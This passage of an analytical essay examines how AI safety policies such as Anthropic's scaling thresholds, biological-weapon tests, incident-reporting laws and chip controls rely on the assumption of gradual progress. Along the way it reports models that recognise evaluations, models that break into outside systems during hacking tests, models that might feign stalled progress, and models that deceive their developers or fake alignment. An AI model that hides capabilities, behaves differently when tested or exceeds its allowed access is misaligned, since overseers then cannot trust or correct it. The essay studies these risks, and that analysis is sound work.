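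Ignored evidence seems the better explanation for the last few years before the accident, because TEPCO had already done much of the first kind of audit. In 2006 a trainee at its headquarters worked out what tsunamis above the design height would do to Unit 5 and suggested countermeasures. In hindsight, TEPCO judged some of them useful, but nobody evaluated them seriously at the time because the staff trusted the society's method.

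The 15.7 m estimate was in real dispute, and there was some reason to ask outside experts to review it. But TEPCO's design teams would not start work on defences until the civil engineers had settled the height. They could have taken cheaper hedging actions, steps that prepare for an assumption to fail, without waiting. TEPCO gives the examples of waterproof battery rooms and spare power supplies, which it thinks might have prevented the worst of the release.

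## Testing schedules that assume gradual progress

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, designed its testing schedule for a certain amount of progress, much as TEPCO had designed its defences at Fukushima for waves up to a certain height. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training before any model outgrew the security measures around it. To keep that promise, the company had to detect dangerous abilities before they fully developed, so it had to decide how often to test its models and how early to stop training.

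### The fourfold interval and the sixfold buffer

Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a better method gets the same result from half the computation, a developer that adopts it and uses as much computation as before doubles its effective compute. The company planned to track effective compute through its models' general performance, such as how well they predict text that was not in their training data.

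Under the policy, Anthropic would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can improve a model after its main training. Anthropic aimed to have the tests trigger early enough that a model that only just triggered one would need about six times as much effective compute to reach the level of real concern.

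Call the trigger level *T*, which puts the level of concern at 6*T*. In the unluckiest case, testers examine a model just below *T*. It does not trigger the test, training continues, and by the next fourfold test effective compute has reached almost 4*T*. The margin left is then

6*T* / 4*T* = 1.5

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, this margin lasts 365 × ln 1.5 / ln *g* days. The table gives the result for two growth rates. Both rates are illustrative, not estimates of any company's actual pace.

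| Growth in a year | Time to quadruple | Time left after a fourfold overshoot | Time left if a three-month test comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 220 days | 64 days | 193 days |
| 100-fold | 110 days | 32 days | 51 days |

At both rates, effective compute takes more than three months to quadruple, so the three-monthly tests help a good deal if testers take them as seriously as the other tests.

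In the time left, staff have to finish the tests and agree on what an unclear result means. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training, and the model would not advance during the pause. Without a pause, the same 64 or 32 days would also have to cover building the safeguards, which Anthropic expected to take substantial effort and planning.

A sudden jump can cross the whole buffer at once, however slowly effective compute was growing before. For a model just below the trigger, the jump must be worth more than a sixfold increase in effective compute. Late in the interval, a jump of just over 1.5-fold is enough.

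In this case, the policy called for Anthropic to lock down the model's weights at once and for its leaders to decide whether the danger justified deleting them. These steps would still help, because criminals cannot use an unreleased model they have no access to. But until the test, the dangerous model would have had only the security designed for a weaker one, and a thief might already have copied it. The promise never to train a model that the company cannot protect therefore depends on the assumption that progress is gradual. The promise not to release such a model depends on it less, since developers can always test again before release.

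Anthropic later loosened the schedule by lengthening its calendar interval from three months to six. Under the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute, now judged by automated tests in risky subjects, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic explained that it used calendar time because it had no better way to measure these improvements. The 2023 policy had suggested that more dangerous models might need tests more often, at every doubling of effective compute.

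The 2025 version also required testers to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques that outsiders could apply to it. If they could not, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This rule is useful when a test is inconclusive, but it does not address a jump in capability between tests.

### Three kinds of continuity

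People who call AI progress continuous may mean different things. Continuity in inputs means capabilities rise smoothly as developers add computation and research effort. Continuity in calendar time means capabilities rise smoothly from month to month, at a pace people can follow. Continuity in consequences means a slightly better model can do only slightly more damage.

Progress can be gradual in one respect without being gradual in the others. If a developer increases its computing power a hundredfold in a month, capabilities may rise smoothly with computing power and still surprise everyone by the end of the month. Smooth gains in capability can also have abrupt consequences. Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in about 0.6 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent per step it succeeds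 in 37 per cent of them, and at 99.9 per cent in 90 per cent. Someone who tested single steps would see a small, steady improvement, even as the attack went from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AI safety, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, is unusually open about which kind of gradual progress it needs. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of the approach, lists five assumptions, including that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as the inputs increase continuously. Shah and colleagues explicitly do not assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time. They think AI might speed up AI research, leaving very little time to notice problems and react.

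Continuity in inputs is enough to justify working step by step. Developers can try a safety method on today's models, see where it fails and prepare for the next foreseeable improvement. They don't need a method that would hold against an AI of unlimited ability. The assumption also supports testing at fixed multiples of effective compute, such as Anthropic's fourfold interval, but not testing every three or six months, because nobody can say how much progress will happen in that time.

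Shah and colleagues propose to deal with acceleration by using AI to speed up safety work as well. This is probably the only way to keep pace if research becomes very fast, but it adds the assumption that AI systems will be as useful and trustworthy in safety research as in the research that makes them more capable.

The approach also leaves open whether consequences grow gradually. The summary cites evidence that most abilities that seem to appear suddenly are artefacts of measurement, and that sudden gains large enough to enable severe harm are extremely rare. Scoring the 100-step attack as a pass or a fail does make smooth progress look abrupt. But for the victim, the attack either succeeds or fails, so the pass-or-fail score is the relevant measure in this case.

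### The argument over steep curves

In the essay *Continuity Assumptions*, Jan Kulveit argues for continuity and distinguishes a true cliff, where a curve jumps from one level to another, from a very steep slope that only looks like a cliff from a distance. On a slope, there are always intermediate systems. For example, an AI that tries to deceive people and does it badly will come before one that does it expertly.

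These in-between systems give developers more than one chance. Kulveit imagines a company that keeps testing a model during training on "tripwire" tasks meant to reveal deception. Because the model does not go from hopeless to lethal in a single training step, the company sees its first clumsy attempts at deception and can slow down or stop. It can also study these attempts, try out remedies and show them to other people as convincing examples. If progress comes in true jumps, the warning signs may never appear, and remedies that worked before a jump may fail after it. Kulveit adds that continuous progress does not make AI safe, since people could still lose control of events gradually.

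The best objection came in the comments under the essay. One commenter asked whether continuous progress would make any practical difference if an AI went from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. In-between systems would exist, but only for minutes or hours. The commenter expected even two years to be wasted, because the problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause. Another commenter suggested that a model might pretend to have stopped improving. A third concluded that what matters is whether change comes faster than people can respond.

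Kulveit replied that the developer controls the training. With fast automatic checks, developers could stop even a 24-hour climb at roughly human level, and a small disaster beforehand might have persuaded them to install such checks. This is a good answer for a company that has the checks and will obey them. Continuity in inputs gives people a chance to stop, but it is a separate assumption that they will respond fast enough, and another that they will stop despite commercial pressure. I think the objection is stronger than the reply for any plan that relies on meetings, laws or new security systems, since none of these can happen in a day.

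### Jumps and faster growth in practice

Technology sometimes advances in large jumps. AI Impacts, a research group, searched for inventions that brought more than a century's worth of progress at once, judged by the earlier rate, and found ten clear cases. One was the atomic bomb, measured by explosive power relative to weight. Such jumps are rare enough that planners should not expect one in any given year, but they cannot rule one out based on the historical record.

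Recent AI progress has combined small jumps with faster growth. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of ability and checked how well the curves predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: an index that combines many tests, a mathematics index, and the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The best overall fit used separate straight lines for older models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models.

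The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may have been slower. The acceleration on those three is still a problem for the 2023 schedule. Reasoning models relied more on trial-and-error training and used more computation when answering. A developer that tracked effective compute only by how well its models predicted text could have missed much of the gain, and would have had to rely on its calendar tests to find it.

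Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the trend line for earlier models on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. Those models had improved by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview appeared to be roughly five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model announced nine days later, was only about a point above the line. Anthropic calculated these scores partly from its own internal tests, so they may overstate the jump if the company tuned its models to those tests.

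Even on Anthropic's figures, the jump would probably not have crossed the whole sixfold buffer. If the earlier trend matched tenfold annual growth in effective compute, five months of extra progress equals a factor of about 2.7. That is well below six, but more than the factor of 1.5 that can remain in the buffer just before a test triggered by fourfold growth.

Later evidence points more towards faster growth. Staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9,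 and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Whether the data show a jump depends partly on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but that the internal models do not. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast matched the data quite well. A combination of a jump and faster growth seems the most reasonable reading.

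The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. In a note on the METR findings, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit later. If so, the pace might now hold steady, but if AI assistance is the main cause, better models could speed up the research again. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the second possibility seriously but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

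Either way, the faster pace has already reduced the safety margin. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its speed means that effective compute grows hundredfold a year instead of tenfold. The time left after a fourfold overshoot then falls from 64 days to 32. Each six-month interval between tests also covers as much progress as a year used to.

### Acting on a forecast

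A developer can gain time by acting on what it expects its next models to do. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic made forecasts before each training run, but they were for information only. The July 2026 version gave expectations more weight. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that one threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from extra computation or other inputs.

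On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which said that it did not believe the model had met the threshold but that this was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

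If growth is fast but smooth, a company that trusts its forecast can start on security months earlier than one that waits for a test result and has only the remaining buffer in which to act. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had similarly recommended evidence that would give earlier warning, objecting that Anthropic's argument overlooked a large acceleration before AI could do all the research by itself.

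But a forecast depends heavily on the judgement of the company that makes it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

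Independent forecasters can also be wrong. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A forecast trigger set by either of them would have gone off late. An early trigger also doesn't guarantee extra time, since earlier in the year Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

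Forecasts are least reliable at predicting jumps, because forecasters mostly extend existing trends. A developer therefore still needs frequent tests and a wide buffer. With a test at every doubling, an unlucky twofold overshoot followed by a Mythos-sized jump of 2.7 times gives a total increase of 5.4 times, which just fits inside the sixfold buffer. With a test only at every fourfold increase, the overshoot can reach fourfold, and the same jump brings the total to nearly 11 times, which exceeds the buffer.

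## Biological-weapon thresholds that assume clear danger signals

Frequent tests and a wide buffer help only if people can interpret the results. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that it could not do this reliably for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, but the results were not strong evidence that the models were either dangerous or safe. This is a problem for if-then commitments, because no one has to act until someone has established that the condition is met.

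### How a warning leads to action

Several things have to happen before anyone acts on a danger. The danger has to appear visibly, such as in a test score or a small accident. A tester or observer has to notice it, and experts have to agree on what it means. If harm has already occurred, investigators have to find the cause. Finally, someone must have a duty to act, because people who are merely free to act can always wait for better evidence.

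If any step fails, the safeguards that depend on it stay unused, however good they are. A developer might build an excellent filter against questions about weapons and plan to switch it on when a model crosses a capability threshold. If testers overlook the capability, or spend a year arguing about it, the filter stays off. At Fukushima, the warning of a 15.7 m flood led to argument but no protective action.

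If each of the five steps works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a warning has only a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of getting through. Making one step perfect raises this to only 41 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and the steps are not independent, since a company with no duty to act has less reason to look hard. But the calculation shows why better tests alone may achieve little. Even a warning that passes every step can arrive too late, because each step adds delay.

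Danger can be hard to notice even for people looking for it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Staff had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth case, from January, so the evidence had been in the company's files for seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Tracing harm to its cause can also be slow, as it was after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

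### Where companies draw the line

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers, nine of which had capability thresholds. Anthropic's policy at the time set its first biological-weapons threshold at a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. OpenAI's threshold was a model that could give novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's was a model that could help attackers with low or medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

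None of these definitions includes a numerical threshold. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 5 to 7 per cent, one company could call the help significant and another could call it trivial without either breaking its policy. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, so a model could cross its threshold even if it adds nothing to what other chatbots already offer.

Thresholds with clearer wording tend to be harder to test. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, described a threshold at which a model could enable a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent. The meaning of that threshold is clear, but no ethical experiment could directly test whether a model has crossed it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to define "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Companies can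 easily measure a test score, but it is hard to know which score corresponds to a dangerous model.

### The zone of ambiguity

Testers can draw a clear conclusion from easier substitute tasks only when models fail them. A model that passes may know a great deal of biology and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company looked for better evidence and supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

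Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Because it was uncertain itself, it had a weak case for asking others to accept new burdens.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind appeared six days before Anthropic's account. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

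For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The researchers who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure of success was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent), which is not a meaningful difference. Other results favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, against 55.3 per cent in the other, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled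 all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40 per cent of the AI group and 19 per cent of the other group to complete the core tasks. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI doubled the odds of success.

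A rough calculation shows how far the main result should change someone's mind. Nine people succeeded, and four of them had AI. If AI makes no difference, a split of exactly four to five has a probability of about 25 per cent. If AI doubles the odds of success, the probability is about 10 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at

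0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25) ≈ 29 per cent

This is a real change, but few people would release a model that might help people make weapons given those odds. Even a perfectly precise result might not have settled whether a model had crossed a threshold, because the companies have not said whether helping novices succeed 1.4 times as often counts as "significant" or "meaningful".

The models were also old by the time the results came out. The trial began with models including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 came out on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, before the participants had finished. When the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was already assessing the risks of Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models are generally more capable, so a clear finding that the 2025 models helped novices would probably have applied to their successors too, but a null result might not. Slow studies are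 therefore much better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out.

A real attacker would face further obstacles, because the trial's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. An attacker might be more persistent, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

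The trial still revealed practical failures that quick tests could not. The models did well on written biology tests but often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. According to the pooled estimate, the models of mid-2025 were unlikely to produce an average improvement of more than about 2.6 times. This is useful evidence against the most alarming interpretations of the written tests, but it doesn't extend to the models of late 2026.

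### Doubts about the evidence

Newer models pose a further problem for testers because they increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

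Recognising a test may or may not change how a model behaves. If it does, a reassuring result may show only how the model behaves when it expects to be checked. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but gives little or no estimate of how much this changes its behaviour. Without that estimate, outsiders cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

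Experts can also reject the evidence for a conclusion that they believe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The company relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. In a May review, METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

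METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Relying on such evidence is reasonable for judging a model already in use, but not for deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a weapon, because an attack could be what reveals the danger.

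### When a company must report an incident

If tests give no clear signal, the next chance to catch a danger may be a real-world incident. California, New York and the EU have written rules on when a developer has to report one. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a guide by IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act.

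| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | A list modelled on California's | 72 hours from establishing, or having reason to believe, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
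| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days respectively from learning of the model's involvement |

The most important difference is how sure the developer has to be before it must report. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, according to City & State New York (2025), and New York's governor had proposed the same rule with the same 15-day deadline. Legislators got the deadline cut to 72 hours and the duty extended to cases where a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A New York developer therefore cannot wait for its experts to agree. The EU code likewise covers cases where a company has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm.

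These deadlines help little if nobody connects the harm to a model. If someone used a chatbot to help start an outbreak, doctors would first have to realise that the outbreak was not natural, and investigators would then have to find the person responsible and the record of the conversations. That could take months, and the developer's 72 hours or 15 days would begin only afterwards.

The American definitions also leave out most near misses. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a company catches a customer trying to extract instructions for a weapon and closes the account, nobody has been harmed, so the company seems to have no incident to report. Yet a run of such attempts is the kind of early signal that planners rely on when they assume that smaller signs of danger will come first.

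Companies have to send the government some information before anything goes wrong. Large developers covered by the New York law must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But the companies make these assessments themselves, and a company in the zone of ambiguity can honestly report that it does not know how large the risk is.

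Officials who receive a warning are required to do little with it. New York's new office must review developers' incident reports but can decide whether to pass them on. Under the California text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, officials "may" send reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after strongly considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. A developer that fails to report in New York faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, but neither state's reporting rules require officials to restrict a model after a report.

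The public will learn about incidents even later. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, under the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

### Do companies act on unclear warnings?

Some critics of if-then commitments think the main problem is that people move the threshold when a warning arrives, rather than that warnings are unclear. If asked in 2020 which behaviour should halt development until someone found a remedy, many AI researchers might have named deceiving people or pretending to share the developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued while people debate whether the examples count. On this view, if a model might be dangerous, a company should take the precautions it promised to take for a model known to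 be dangerous.

The history of biological testing fits this argument to some extent. It would once have been alarming for a model to pass the quick tests, but testers now regard that result as inconclusive. Anthropic had also left the safeguards for higher levels of danger largely undefined, and it rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, before its models reached those levels.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. The tests turned out to be poor guides to what a novice can do in a laboratory, and a company that learns this ought to change how it interprets them. It can be hard for outsiders to tell an honest correction from a convenient excuse, so it is fairer to check whether the company kept its safeguards off while it argued about the evidence.

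By that check, Anthropic handled its first serious biological threshold well. In May 2025 it activated its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, which include filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution, which in effect reversed the burden of proof. The filters may block harmless questions from legitimate biologists, but that is a modest drawback if the alternative is to wait for proof that a model is dangerous.

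Anthropic could also introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but it doubts that either will be true at higher levels. For those levels, its earlier policy called for protection against the most capable state hackers. RAND considers this impossible at present and thinks it will probably need help from national security agencies. The critics' argument is stronger at these levels, because a company may accept some blocked questions when it cannot rule out a danger, but it will find it much harder to accept a long delay for the same reason, or to persuade its competitors to join it.

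## Chip controls and compute thresholds that assume few actors

A company that delays a dangerous model achieves little if its competitors carry on. Governments may not have to persuade each competitor if they can control something that all of them need, and a popular candidate is computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for it. Chips are physical goods, so they can't be copied and shared as easily as data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI.

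### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas no one can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and the operations they perform. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies dominating several of the hardest steps.

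| Step | Main companies |
|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (US), with Google and Broadcom (US) and Huawei (China) well behind |
| Building the machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only seller |
| Manufacturing the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) makes most of them |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |

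A government that can influence ASML and TSMC can therefore affect the supply of nearly every advanced AI chip in the world.

Export controls depend on few suppliers being able to make AI chips, while laws that apply above a set amount of training computation depend on few developers being able to afford enough chips to train a dangerous model. Either assumption could fail while the other held. China could build a complete chip industry of its own while training stayed extremely expensive, or training could become cheap while Nvidia still sold most of the chips.

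Sastry and colleagues foresaw most of the ways compute controls could fail. Algorithms and hardware improve, so the same result takes fewer chips. Some specialised models might be dangerous despite needing little compute. Controls also give people a reason to divert chips, evade the rules or build a separate supply chain.

### Two measures that rely on few actors

Since October 2022 the US government has required companies to get a licence to export advanced AI chips, or much of the equipment for making them, to China. It has both tightened and loosened the rules since then. Loosening them can have a large effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in a single year would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

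Unlike chip controls, legal thresholds leave developers free to buy chips but impose duties on them once a training run is large enough. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

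Compute thresholds don't measure danger, but a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so regulators who are willing to enforce the thresholds know early which models to examine. The thresholds also spare small companies and universities, which is fair as long as only large training runs produce dangerous models.

Two trends make a fixed compute threshold outdated, and no single number can follow both. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. Longterm Wiki reports that Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by June 2025. Legislators who want to regulate only the newest and largest models will have to keep raising the threshold. But as training methods improve, developers can reach any given level of ability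 with less computation, which is a reason to lower it.

The EU partly addresses this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable, and can change the threshold. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Both provisions help only if officials learn about a capable model that the threshold missed.

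### How fast a dangerous capability becomes cheap

Suppose that someone trains the first model that can help with a particular dangerous task, and that this takes 10²⁶ operations. If better methods divide the computation needed by *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ operations. It falls to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after

*t* = ln 10 / ln *r*

years. With *r* = 3, this is about 2.1 years. A developer could by then train an equally dangerous model at the very edge of the EU's threshold, having slipped below California's almost at once.

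Until recently, the usual estimate was that the computing power needed for a given model fell threefold each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this estimate to calculate that a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. To keep detecting such models, inspectors must therefore either monitor more computing power each year or monitor very widely from the start.

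Newer estimates are higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds yearly reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, though it describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a 60-fold reduction. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the published estimates, criticises nearly all of them, and gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That survey is the most useful guide, mainly because it makes clear how poor the data are.

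To see who could afford the training, we assume that one H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed, and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. The table shows what the same capability would cost two years later if rental prices did not change.

| Yearly fall in computation | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | Computation after two years | Cost after two years |
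|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | $35 million |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $15 million |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10²⁴ | $1.4 million |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 4 × 10²² | $56,000 |

The likely buyers of a $139 million training run are governments, large companies and start-ups with rich investors. They would also include many universities, thousands of ordinary businesses and a well-funded criminal group if the price were $1.4 million. Cheaper hardware would lower both figures further, since Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar rises by 49 per cent a year. But the figures cover only one successful training run, and leave out failed experiments, data and the salaries of people who know how to train a model.

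Savings found in large training runs may also not carry over to small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations, both of which save more at larger scales. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some innovations may even do harm at small scales. These effects of scale make the 50-fold row, where the computation falls the furthest, the hardest to believe.

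Much of the saving may also come from better data instead of better algorithms, for example through distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. Distillation helps developers catch up more than get ahead, because the stronger model has to exist first. A capability that is a year or two old should therefore become cheap to reproduce sooner than a new one.

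### The Chinese compute gap

The best evidence that chip controls still work comes from a comparison of data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that estimated how much power the computers could use. Combining this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the operational chips there were equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, and they found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

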